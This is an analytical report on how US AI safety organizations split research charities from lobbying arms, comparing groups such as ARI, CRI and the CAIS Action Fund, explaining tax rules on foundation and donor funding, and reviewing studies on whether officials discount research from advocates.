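Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the lobbying group, seems to have formed before its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Carson and Gastfriend launched ARI on March 6, 2024, and its registration as a lobbying client took effect five days later. In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024), they promised "policy advocacy in the public interest", funded by individuals and not by industry, but did not mention a sister charity. The Center later said in a Q&A that gifts might be deductible only "upon IRS approval", so it was apparently still waiting for the IRS to recognize it as a charity.

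The two organizations' names share "Responsible Innovation" but have different initials, as Alliance for Justice recommends. Their websites are less distinct, because CRI's description of itself, including how it differs from ARI, is a page on ARI's site. This is legally safer than the Action Fund's arrangement, since the charity doesn't host anything the lobbying group publishes, but it makes the charity look to readers like a department of the lobbying group.

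ARI began with a single director. According to the tax return on Siviq, it added two more in 2024 as it "grew and matured". Federal tax law allows a one-person board, but such a board can hardly have acted as a check on the founders. ARI also has a lease on its own balance sheet. Its address changed from one near Capitol Hill in its 2024 lobbying report to one a few blocks from the White House in an outside firm's registration in late 2025.

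Two other organizations are linked to ARI and CRI. ARI has a political action committee, with Gastfriend as treasurer, that filed a report with the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026). Carson helps lead Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Carson therefore connects CRI's analysts to election spending that neither CRI nor ARI controls.

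| | Center for AI Safety and Action Fund | CRI and ARI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | The arm adds "Action Fund" to the charity's name | Both include "Responsible Innovation" |
| Which came first | The charity | Apparently the arm |
| Websites | The arm uses a branch of the charity's site | The charity has a page on the arm's site |
| Arm's income in 2024 | $3.6 million | $5.2 million |
| Arm's spending in 2024 | $2.4 million | $2.6 million |
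| A funder of both halves | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy |
| Does the arm do research? | Yes | Yes |

### Does ARI leave research to its charity?

CRI says that ARI "focuses on lobbying, advocacy, and political activities", while CRI itself concentrates on issue promotion, policy research and education. Most readers would expect the two groups' research to come from CRI, the charity.

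Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) produces a good deal of policy research. Its *Research* page lists eleven reports published between April 2025 and July 2026, on subjects from autonomous weapons to the labor market. Policy research already made up about a fifth of ARI's spending in 2024.

Some of these reports argue for a policy in the title, such as *Growing Up With Chatbots: Why We Need National Minor Safety Benchmarks*. Others are closer to what Pielke's honest broker would write. An August 2025 report, for example, compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents, including ordinary liability and immunity for companies that take precautions.

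The hardest case for the split is ARI's work on federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of H.R. 1, a budget bill. ARI opposed the ban. On June 12 it published a study of what the ban would do to state laws. On June 20 it published another report, which found that state AI laws did not reduce public interest in generative AI and might increase its use. Legis1, a trade site that tracks lobbying, lists H.R. 1 among the measures ARI lobbied on. ARI was therefore lobbying on a bill and publishing research that helped its side, both under the same name.

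None of this breaks the law, and it doesn't strictly contradict what CRI wrote, because a group can focus on lobbying and also do research. The firm promise is about the charity, which undertakes to work "exclusively" on activities other than lobbying. Tax law would allow it some lobbying. By giving up that allowance, CRI can make a clearer claim about itself, which outsiders can check against its tax return.

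ARI also has practical reasons to publish reports itself. They can be one-sided and can go straight into a lobbying campaign, and the two organizations don't have to bill each other for the work. The disadvantage is that the analyst's name appears under that of a registered lobbying organization, so having two organizations doesn't protect her reputation for neutrality.

### Groups whose structure is harder to see

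Humans First, a conservative populist campaign for limits on AI, has both a charity and a 501(c)(4) group called Humans First Action. Its best-known work is a tour of town hall meetings in ten cities, and it has little research for this legal separation to protect.

A group's name can suggest that it is a separate advocacy arm, but doesn't prove it. The Alliance for Secure AI Action has "Action" in its name, as many advocacy arms do. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists three lobbyists, including its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, and seven measures, most of them about chip exports or harm from AI. Charities and 501(c)(4) groups file the same form, which has no line for tax status, so the report doesn't show which kind of group this is.

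The same problem arises with Encode, which began as a youth movement for AI regulation. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed by Encode's Sunny Gandhi, is far more specific than ARI's entries. It lists a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, a defense research program on the reliability of AI, and the preemption provisions in H.R. 1. Encode reported to the U.S. Senate (2025) that it spent $50,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, a rate of $200,000 a year. An electing charity could legally spend that much on lobbying if it spent $1.25 million in total, so the amount, like the form, doesn't show what kind of organization Encode is.

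### Lobbying without a research charity

The Center for AI Policy tried to do all its work in one lobbying organization. It drafted a model bill for Congress that would require licenses for advanced AI, have independent auditors test AI systems, and give the government emergency powers. When it judged that bill too ambitious to pass soon, it promoted smaller ones on whistleblowers and cybersecurity.

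It also did a lot of what think tanks do. It published reports on whistleblowers, open-source AI and competition with China, and held eight briefings that reached more than 150 congressional staff. Its team met with staff more than 400 times over two years. By its own account, three congressional offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, and several others invited it to propose AI safety measures for defense and spending bills.

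That is mildly encouraging for groups that don't want separate research and lobbying arms, because some offices evidently took advice from an organization that openly lobbied. But the account comes from the center's own side and leaves out the offices that ignored the center, and nobody knows whether a research charity with the same staff would have done better.

According to Legis1, the center's whole lobbying team was three people, including its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, and a former House aide with more than 16 years' experience. It reported $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second. Two members of the founding team had already left when it ran out of money and closed later that year. Former staff have blamed rapid hiring, people in the wrong jobs, disagreements over strategy, and funders who set a very high standard for advocacy.

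The closure is weak evidence against the single-organization model, because the center had other problems and similar groups have survived. But it does show one weakness, which is that when donors lost confidence in the lobbying, there was no charity to keep the analysts employed on tax-deductible gifts.

The AI Policy Network has continued with a similar model and better-connected lobbyists. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026, which appears to be the network's, lists two former Republican congressmen and five former congressional aides as lobbyists. The issues they lobbied on included "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The report lists dozens of measures, including bills on chip security and whistleblowers, and funding for research on keeping AI systems under human control. A group like this offers access, persistence and a clear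 position rather than neutral analysis for aides. Its staff don't have to keep track of which of two employers they are working for.

### Charities without an arm

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a research organization with no lobbying arm. It has operated under fiscal sponsorship, meaning an existing charity takes legal responsibility for a project and receives tax-deductible donations on its behalf. The project then doesn't need its own board, tax return or application to the IRS. Any lobbying by the institute's analysts counts against the sponsor's limit, so the sponsor has a strong reason to monitor their lobbying.

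The institute's analysts can still recommend policies, and even endorse bills in a full and fair report. If an aide asks whether a sister organization is campaigning for the same bill, the analysts can say no. But they can't follow a report with months of lobbying, so they depend on other groups to pick up their ideas.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, campaigns directly, without a separate arm. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into AI safety and now puts much of its effort into persuading the public and governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It can do a lot of this without lobbying in the legal sense, for instance by publishing a book with no call to action or arguing for a treaty that the United States has not begun to negotiate.

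PauseAI US, another charity, relies on protests and volunteers. This suits the 501(h) election unusually well, because volunteers' time doesn't count against the charity's lobbying allowance, though staff time spent organizing them can.

A charity can also hold ordinary lobbying meetings. Legis1 names Palisade Research, a charity that runs experiments on dangerous behavior in AI models, among the organizations actively lobbying on AI. The same organization therefore publishes the experiments and argues for policy in Congress. Readers who distrust that combination can see it more easily than when two organizations with similar names divide the work.

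### Which AI safety group lobbies the most?

Some 2026 advice to donors put the Action Fund's 2025 lobbying spending at $310,000 and called the fund the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) group. If "biggest" refers to lobbying spending, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because ARI very probably spent more.

| Group | Period | Lobbying | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARI | July to September 2024 | $230,000 | ARI's report to Congress |
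| ARI | April 2024 to early 2026 | $2.81 million | Legis1's total |
| Action Fund | 2025 | $310,000 to $420,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Center for AI Policy | January to June 2025 | $151,756 | Legis1 |
| Encode | April to June 2025 | $50,000 | Encode's report to Congress |

ARI's official figure comes from the report it filed with the U.S. Senate for the third quarter of 2024. To spend less than $310,000 in all of 2025, ARI would have had to cut its lobbying by about two-thirds from that quarter's rate. Instead, it seems to have been expanding its lobbying. The lobbying firm Neil Hill Global Strategies registered to work for it from November 2025.

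Payments to outside firms suggest the same thing. According to Legis1, ARI has paid three earlier firms $980,000 since 2024. ARI's tax return shows that it paid two outside lobbying firms $467,500 in 2024, so it must have paid most of the remaining $510,000 or so in 2025. The return lists only contractors paid more than $100,000, so the third firm could have earned up to that amount in 2024 without appearing on it. That would still leave more than $400,000 for 2025, not counting spending on ARI's own lobbyists.

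Legis1's totals may not be reliable. It described Neil Hill's two lobbyists as having no congressional experience, but the firm's own *Lobbying Registration* shows that both had worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and the Senate Commerce Committee. Its running total for the Center for AI Policy rose by $48,000 in the second quarter of 2025, from $483,720 to $531,720, although it reported $74,165 for that quarter. The $2.81 million for ARI may also count the outside firms twice. Subtracting the full $980,000 for those firms would leave $1.83 million, still much more than the Action Fund is likely to have spent.

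The Action Fund's own figure is uncertain for a similar reason. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* adds $110,000 for an outside firm, Michael Best, to the $310,000, for a total of $420,000. If the Action Fund followed the reporting rules, the $310,000 already includes what it paid the firm. The wiki attributes its total to Senate filings, but its automated check could not confirm the total because the link led to an empty search form.

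Federal lobbying is also only part of what these arms do. The Action Fund's $310,000 in federal lobbying is about an eighth of its total spending the year before. Its other spending could include research, events, work on state bills and appeals to the public, which federal lobbying reports don't cover.

The amounts show which groups need a separate arm for legal reasons. If ARI had been an electing charity with the same $2.6 million budget in 2024, it could have spent about $280,000 on lobbying. It reported $230,000 in one quarter, so it could not do its present work as a charity of that size. The Action Fund's federal lobbying is closer to the limit. An electing charity that spent $3.2 million a year would have an allowance of exactly $310,000, although the tax definition of lobbying would also count work on state bills.

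### How the industry's allies use the same forms

The pairs above connect a lobbying group to a research charity. Build American AI is instead the nonprofit side of Leading the Future, which the Brennan Center describes as a network of super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups. AI investors and executives fund the network, which opposes strict state regulation of AI. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption.

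That one campaign cost almost four times ARI's total spending in 2024, and 40 times the most that any electing charity may spend on grassroots lobbying in a year without paying tax. It would not appear in a comparison of lobbying reports because it was aimed at the public.

Leamer has also spoken on technology policy for years as head of the Digital First Project, which describes itself as a nonprofit that works to widen internet access and promote "market-friendly policies". Transformer found that Digital First has no legal existence of its own. Leamer said it was a project of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) group set up in 2022 by Stephen DeMaura. DeMaura was then a vice president of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, where Leamer was also a vice president.

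Most of American Resolve's money went to the firm:

| Year | American Resolve's spending | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
| 2023 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |

In 2022 the group reported no payroll. Its 2024 return lists $157,500 in spending but not the recipients, and by then a Targeted Victory partner was running the group. The firm also has links to the newer network. One of its co-founders helps run Leading the Future, and one of its former managing directors is both president of Build American AI and secretary of American Resolve.

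Nonprofits often pay consultants. In 2024, for example, 18% of ARI's spending went to outside lobbying firms. American Resolve is unusual because people from the firm controlled the nonprofit that was paying it. Its donors are also secret, so readers of Digital First's work can't tell whose views the firm was being paid to promote. Transformer notes that Meta hired Targeted Victory in 2022 for a campaign against TikTok, and that Digital First ran advertisements against TikTok early the next year. This suggests but doesn't prove that Meta paid for the advertisements.

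Leamer did not address the details. He replied that Transformer and its staff had received money from, or worked for, organizations on an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. Transformer gets funding from donors who also support AI safety groups, which is a fair reason to read its account carefully. However, it publishes a list of its donors, and Leamer declined to provide one for his three organizations. The spending figures come from public tax returns.

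The most telling fact about apparent neutrality is that congressional committees and the White House quoted Leamer while he was running Digital First. They may have known who he was and agreed with him. But the lack of a corporation, board or staff behind the think-tank-like name didn't stop them from quoting him, so at least some official readers either don't check an organization's structure or don't mind what they find.

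### Control, cost and apparent neutrality

Each arrangement involves a different trade-off between control, cost and how independent the research looks. The last column below is a judgment about that appearance, not a measurement of trust.

| Arrangement | Example | Control | Main cost | How neutral the research looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair with one name | Center for AI Safety and Action Fund | Can be very close | Two sets of accounts and filings | The name points straight to the lobbying |
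| Pair with two names | CRI and ARI | Can be very close | Two sets of accounts and filings | Better for the charity's reports than for the arm's |
| Lobbying group alone | AI Policy Network | One board | No deductible gifts | Openly one-sided |
| Research charity alone | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | One board, or a sponsor's | Little lobbying | No lobbying sister to explain |
| Campaigning charity | MIRI | One board | Limits on lobbying and no election work | The research carries the campaign's name |
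| Nonprofit run by a consulting firm | American Resolve | The firm's own people | Secrecy invites suspicion | Good until someone reads the tax return |

The administrative cost of a second organization is minor for a group as large as ARI. If it is $25,000 a year, as in the earlier example, that is about 1% of what ARI spent in 2024. At a group with five staff, the same amount could be a large part of a junior analyst's salary, which helps to explain why small research groups have no separate arm or operate under a sponsor.

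The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has an advantage over CRI on control because nobody at the institute also has to run a lobbying campaign, and CRI can't make up for that with careful bookkeeping. CRI could easily narrow the gap by moving its page off ARI's website and publishing CRI and ARI's more balanced studies, such as the comparison of approaches to AI agents, under its own name.

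## How do tax rules shape what AI funders support?

Almost any American donor can fund a research charity, but fewer can fund its advocacy arm. Private foundations and some other large sources of charitable money may not pay for the arm's lobbying, and individuals who pay for it get no tax deduction. Both rules push AI safety money toward research. They probably don't fully explain why research gets more money than advocacy, because funders have also been wary of supporting campaigning that the law allows.

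### What a private foundation may pay for

According to the IRS, a private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and another 100% if it doesn't correct the violation in time. Spending $100,000 on lobbying could lead to $120,000 in tax. A manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can personally owe 5% of it, up to $10,000, unless a lawyer approved it in a reasoned written opinion.

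The rules are much looser when the foundation gives to a public charity that lobbies. It may give general support as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. A grant is earmarked if there is a written or oral agreement to use it that way. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies its state legislature on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

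Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation's grant for a specific project may be no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a project costs $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying, the foundation may give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, the last $20,000 counts as lobbying and the foundation owes $4,000 in tax. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give $100,000 each and cover the whole project, including the lobbying, without either owing tax.

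The foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity plans to spend half of its $100,000 annual budget on lobbying but spends $90,000. The foundation's first payment of $40,000 is not taxable, because the foundation had no reason to expect the overspending. If the foundation knows about the overspending but pays another $40,000, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second payment is taxable.

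Grants to 501(c)(4) groups take far more work. The foundation has to exercise "expenditure responsibility", whose duties are set out in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*. Before making the grant, the foundation looks into the group's history and managers. An officer of the group then signs a commitment that the group will report each year on the money, repay anything it misuses, and spend none of it on lobbying, elections or voter registration drives. The foundation also reports the grant to the IRS. Failing in any of these duties can make the grant taxable. The IRS ruled that one foundation had failed because it left a grant off its annual return, even though it later reported the grant on an amended return.

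A foundation that follows the procedure avoids tax however the group spends the money, according to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non Public Charity* (2024), though the IRS expects the foundation to try to recover any money the group diverts. A foundation could therefore pay for ARI's study of AI agents but not for its lobbying on federal preemption. A grant for the study might still help the lobbying, since ARI could then spend other donors' money on lobbying instead of research.

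### Donor-advised funds and employer matching

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when she puts money in and later recommends which organizations should receive it. *Using All the Tools in the Toolkit*, a guide for donors from the consulting group Bridgespan (Bielak, Jain et al., 2024), explains that a community foundation may make grants for a 501(c)(4) group's lobbying, but not from the donor-advised funds it holds. Someone who puts $1 million into such a fund has therefore ruled out giving it to an advocacy arm for lobbying, perhaps years before she decides what to support.

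Many employers match their staff's gifts to charities, but often not gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. The match can matter more than the tax deduction. Suppose an engineer saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar she gives to charity. If she gives $10,000 and her employer matches it, the charity gets $20,000 and she pays $6,500 after tax. If she gives $6,500 to the advocacy arm instead, it gets less than a third as much for the same cost to her.

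| Source of money | Can it pay for a charity's research? | Can it pay for an advocacy arm's lobbying? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private foundation | Yes | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | No |
| Employer matching | Usually | Often not |
| Community foundation's general money | Yes | Yes, within its own lobbying limit |
| Individual | Yes, often with a deduction | Yes, without a deduction |
| A funder's own 501(c)(4) group | Yes | Yes |

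Some large funders get around the problem by using the option in the last row. For example, a 501(c)(4) group affiliated with Atlantic Philanthropies, a private foundation that has since closed, gave $27 million to a campaign for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

### What a gift costs the donor

The tax advantage of giving to charity shrank slightly in 2026. For people who itemize, the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) lists a new floor under the charitable deduction and a new limit on what deductions are worth to those in the top tax bracket. Under the floor, donors can deduct only gifts above 0.5% of their adjusted gross income, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025).

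The other change reduces a top-bracket taxpayer's itemized deductions by 2/37ths. *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) shows that each dollar of deductions then saves 35 cents in tax (37 × 35/37) instead of 37. The top bracket begins at $640,600 of taxable income for a single person and $768,700 for a married couple (IRS, 2025).

Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity and makes no other charitable gifts that year:

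- The first 0.5% of her income, or $25,000, is not deductible.
- She deducts the remaining $975,000.
- At 35%, she saves $341,250 in federal tax.
- The gift therefore costs her $658,750.

Giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) group would cost her the same. (Under the 2025 rules, the gift to charity would have saved her $370,000 in tax.) The charity would receive about 52% more than the group, so on these numbers she should choose the group only if she thinks a dollar does at least one and a half times as much good there. State taxes would change the result, and gifts of shares need a separate calculation.

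For many smaller donors, the difference is small or zero:

| Donor | Gift to charity | Federal tax saved | Equally costly gift to a 501(c)(4) group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million income, no other gifts | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 |
| $3 million income, no other gifts | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| $3 million income, floor already met by other gifts | $15,000 | $5,250 | $9,750 |
| Married couple in the 22% bracket who don't itemize | $2,000 | $440 | $1,560 |

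The second and third donors differ only because the floor applies to the year's total gifts. The couple's example comes from UF/IFAS's *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions* (2026), which explains that couples who take the standard deduction can now also deduct up to $2,000 in gifts of money. Beyond that, choosing a charity saves them no tax. In 2023, only 9% of all tax returns included itemized deductions, but 83% of those with incomes of $5 million or more did. The deduction therefore favors research most strongly among the donors who can give the most.

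### Do AI safety donors neglect advocacy?

An argument that circulated among AI safety donors in 2026 used this arithmetic to recommend smaller gifts to 501(c)(4) groups in place of larger ones to charities. Research, it held, already had plenty of money, and nobody would make AI companies adopt the results without new laws. Its main evidence was a set of large grants from 2025:

| Recipient | What it does | Grants | Funder |
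| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | Research fellowships | Nearly $40 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI systems | $36.6 million | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | More than $30 million | Several |
| BlueDot Impact | Training for people entering the field | $25.6 million | Coefficient Giving |

These grants total about $130 million. Comparing them with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reportedly spent on lobbying in 2025, as the argument does, exaggerates the gap. A grant can pay for all of an organization's work over several years, while the $310,000 covers one group's federal lobbying in a single year and is not the largest such total. Two of the four recipients mainly train people, some of whom may end up in policy.

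In 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy made a broader estimate that direct advocacy accounted for about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, with a range of 1% to 15%. Total spending was also uncertain, between $400 million and $2 billion, so the amount for advocacy could be anywhere from $4 million to $300 million. If 2024 is a guide, the bottom of that range is too low, because ARI and the Action Fund alone raised $8.8 million that year. But even $20 million would be much less than the four recipients in the table received.

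The same writer cited an estimate that AI governance groups employ three researchers for every advocate. The imbalance is far smaller by this measure than by the 2.5% figure, mostly because the staffing estimate leaves out technical research, which receives much of the money. The staffing ratio is more relevant to someone deciding between a policy think tank and its advocacy arm.

One of several objections other donors raised to the 2026 argument was that it undercounted policy grants. Its writer had found only three among the 158 grants listed by Coefficient's fund for advanced AI: one to the think tank RAND, one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and one for a policy fellowship. A reader pointed out at least five more, each over $1 million, including grants to the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI and an advocacy group called Global Shield.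 The writer conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method, but replied that all the added grantees appeared to be charities. The correction badly weakens the claim that Coefficient ignored policy, but does much less to weaken the claim that it rarely funds 501(c)(4) groups.

One donor raised a more serious objection, that donors should distinguish research from advocacy, not charities from 501(c)(4) groups. MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US are all charities that campaign, and the donor thought that all of them except perhaps MIRI were also short of money. Foundations and donor-advised funds can legally support them, so if tax law were the main obstacle to funding advocacy, these charities should be nearly as well funded as research groups. Their shortage of money suggests that many funders are reluctant to support campaigning under any tax status.

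The tax distinction still matters to individual donors because it determines who else can fund the same work. If a donor doesn't support a campaigning charity, a foundation might. Fewer funders can support an advocacy arm's lobbying, so a donation for that lobbying is more likely to pay for work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

### Legal barriers and chosen caution

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the Center for AI Policy, the Action Fund and Encode, among others. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity that also makes grants, has its own 501(c)(4) group and has funded Encode. Founders Pledge leaves 501(c)(4) groups out of its AI recommendations, so it recommends CRI to its donors but not ARI. These funders work under the same tax code, so they differ at least partly by choice.

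Coefficient Giving is harder to classify. In August 2024 it gave ARI $3 million for general support. If ARI received all of it in 2024, the grant was more than half of the $5.2 million ARI raised that year. A private foundation could not have let ARI spend the grant on lobbying, so either the agreement prohibited lobbying or the money came from a source without that restriction.

The grant shows that Coefficient was willing to back a lobbying organization, but a review of public grants a year later found no other 501(c)(4) group on its list. Funders don't publish every grant, and political grants are among the most likely to be missing. Some donors think Coefficient avoids political fights to protect its reputation, and that ARI was acceptable because it works with both parties. This is their guess, not Coefficient's own explanation, but it has some indirect support. By January 2025, Coefficient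 had reportedly stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Tax law is very unlikely to have been the reason, because foundations can fund think tanks that are charities as easily as any other charity.

Funders can have good reasons to be cautious about advocacy. A weak research project mostly wastes money, but a clumsy lobbying campaign could make AI safety a partisan cause or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. Funders may also worry that a poor lobbyist will use up the little time congressional aides have for the subject. Lobbying is also hard to judge from outside because so much of it happens in private meetings. Advocates reply that AI is becoming a political issue anyway, and that holding back leaves industry lobbyists unopposed. Each side may be right about different groups, so funders have good reason to hire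 people who can tell competent lobbyists from incompetent ones. By one advocate's count, major AI safety funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

### One donor behind both halves

None of these rules stops the same donor from funding both a charity and its advocacy arm. A wealthy individual can make a deductible gift to the charity for a study of a licensing bill, then a nondeductible gift to the advocacy arm for the campaign to pass it. The deduction gives her a reason to split her money this way, because research costs her less when she funds it through the charity.

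Bielak and colleagues advise donors who are new to political giving to start with the advocacy arms of charities they already support. Their example is Let's Grow Kids, a Vermont charity whose advocacy arm helped win $125 million a year in public money for childcare. One of its directors said that long relationships with the charity's funders "made it easier to invite them into the c4 space".

In both of the main AI safety pairs, the charity and its lobbying arm share a funder. Coefficient funds CRI and ARI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funds the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. Legal separation therefore doesn't make the charity financially independent of the people who pay for the lobbying. An analyst whose study undermines a bill the lobbying arm supports might disappoint the funder who pays her salary, even if she has never met the arm's staff and the two boards share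 no members.

How much this matters depends on the terms of the funding. A three-year grant for general support lets the charity choose its research questions and publish findings the funder dislikes, at least until renewal. A one-year grant to study the arm's preferred bill gives the funder much more influence. The ban on earmarking does little to limit that influence, because it stops a foundation from directing a charity's lobbying but not from choosing its research topics. A charity with many donors, none of them essential, would be better protected than one with a single funder, even if the latter had a perfect cost-sharing agreement.

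## Do officials and the public discount research from advocates?

Officials find a report less credible when they think it comes from a think tank or advocacy group rather than a university, but they may be just as persuaded by it. American congressional staff often turn to lobbyists before researchers. The public mostly tolerates experts and charities that take sides, at least on less divisive subjects.

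The evidence is all indirect. No published experiment appears to have varied an organization's tax status, or told only some readers that the charity behind a report has a lobbying arm. Researchers have instead studied source effects, or changes in how credible a text seems when only its stated author or institution changes. They have also studied what experts lose, if anything, by advocating openly.

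A reputation for advocacy could hurt a charity's analyst in three ways. Suppose the analyst sends a Senate aide a report saying that licensing frontier AI models would cost small developers very little. The aide might distrust the charity, doubt the claim, or refuse to meet the analyst. She can have one of these reactions without the others. For example, she might distrust a lobbyist but believe his figure because she can check it, and take his call because her boss needs an answer by the afternoon.

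### The same text under another name

The clearest evidence that the source of research affects its credibility comes from a study of policy analysts in the government of British Columbia, Canada. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) gave the analysts summaries of research by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. The research covered the minimum wage and income splitting, a tax policy that lets couples divide their income to reduce their tax. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the stated authors without changing the text. The analysts then rated each summary on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

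In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein describes two of the switches. The Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had studied raising the province's minimum wage. Under the institute's name, the study got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage research. When analysts thought University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300%. When Doberstein attributed a paper by University of Toronto economists to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

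Changes in odds look larger than the matching changes in the share of readers who find a study credible, but these effects are big by either measure. If 30% of analysts had found the Fraser study at least somewhat credible under its own name, almost quadrupling the odds would raise that share to a little over 60%. If 80% had said the same of the Toronto paper, a 68% cut in the odds would lower the share to 56%.

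*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (Doberstein 2017) reports similar results in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016), a conference paper covering 701 analysts in four provinces, describes the pattern as a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to one province's civil service.

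Universities ranked first for credibility, think tanks second and advocacy groups last. The advocacy groups included a small-business lobby and the Canadian Labour Congress, which is a federation of unions. The gap between second and third place matters most for a research charity paired with a separate lobbying group. The charity can't usually call itself a university, but it can hope that readers will treat it as a think tank if the other group does the lobbying. Doberstein gives odds for switches in both directions between a university and a think tank, but only the ranking for advocacy groups, so it isn't clear how much a charity would gain by moving from third place to second.

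Analysts could also infer political leanings from the labels. The Fraser Institute and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives have well-known leanings, and Doberstein found that analysts considered sources much less credible when they saw them as more ideological. Analysts may have been discounting think tanks whose conclusions they could predict, rather than think tanks in general. If so, a new, unknown AI charity might lose only a little credibility until readers learn that its sister organization is campaigning for a bill.

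This finding may not apply to a Senate aide. Provincial analysts are career officials who serve whichever party is in power, while an aide serves one politician and may care more about which side a source supports than about whether it is neutral. The Canadian analysts also had to rate several texts for credibility, which probably drew their attention to the authors' names. And Doberstein measured whether they thought the research was credible, not whether they would use it in a briefing.

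### What congressional staff say about bias

Interviews with congressional staff also suggest that labels matter, though they can't show how much. *Who Isn't Biased?* draws on interviews with 16 staff members who handled energy, environment and science. It concludes that perceived bias and perceived expertise are both critical to how staff evaluate sources of scientific information. But people are often poor judges of what sways them, so Doberstein secretly changed the labels instead of asking analysts what they thought of think tanks.

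A follow-up brought the total to 58 staff. *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "substantive" use of science, to work out a position, from "strategic" use, to defend a position the office already holds. Staff named perceived bias as a barrier to strategic use nearly as often as they did for substantive use. According to Faunalytics, 71% named it for strategic use.

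Staff used science strategically, to defend an existing position, 73% of the time, and used it to develop a new position only 19% of the time. An aide whose boss already supports a licensing bill needs a report that the bill's opponents can't easily dismiss, so she has to consider how other people will see its author. If the author's charity has an arm that lobbies for the bill, she might believe the report and still prefer to quote someone else.

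Scientific training may make the source matter less, possibly because people who can evaluate the evidence themselves depend less on the author's reputation. The researchers also surveyed 68 scientists and engineers spending a year in Congress as fellows, and only 28% named biased sources as an obstacle. But Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) report in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that the fellows, like other staff, mostly used science to support decisions their offices had already made.

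The interviews are more relevant than the Canadian experiment in one respect, because they were with real congressional aides. But energy and the environment are among the most polarized subjects in Congress. Party positions on AI are less settled, so more offices may still be making up their minds, and aides in those offices have more reason to worry that a report leaves something out.

### Distrusted, but no less persuasive?

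An experiment with politicians in Chile seems at first to contradict Doberstein's. For *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz surveyed about 300 elected officials, from local councilors to members of Congress, in spring 2022. Cruz first asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much a politician like them would trust several sources of information. Asking about a similar politician makes people less likely to give the answer that sounds best. Academics and a government environmental agency averaged 5.5, and interest groups averaged 4.3.

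The interest groups' scores varied a good deal. The association of private banks scored 3.6 and Oceana, an environmental group, scored 4.4. An invented housing association scored 5.0, which was not significantly below the government agency's 5.2. The politicians evidently didn't distrust a group just because it was an interest group, and seem to have needed to know something about it first. Ideology mattered too. Left-wing politicians gave a bank workers' union 4.9, while right-wing politicians gave it 3.9.

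Cruz then asked the same politicians to read short briefs on three policy proposals. Each brief listed benefits and costs, and Cruz randomly varied which source it credited with pointing out the costs. The politicians rated each proposal from 1 to 10. If they gave more weight to critics they trusted, they should have rated a proposal lower when a trusted source criticized it.

| Proposal | More trusted critic | Score | Less trusted critic | Score |
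| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing density rules | An academic | 5.5 | The invented housing association | 5.4 |
| More nuclear energy | The environmental agency | 3.8 | Oceana | 4.3 |
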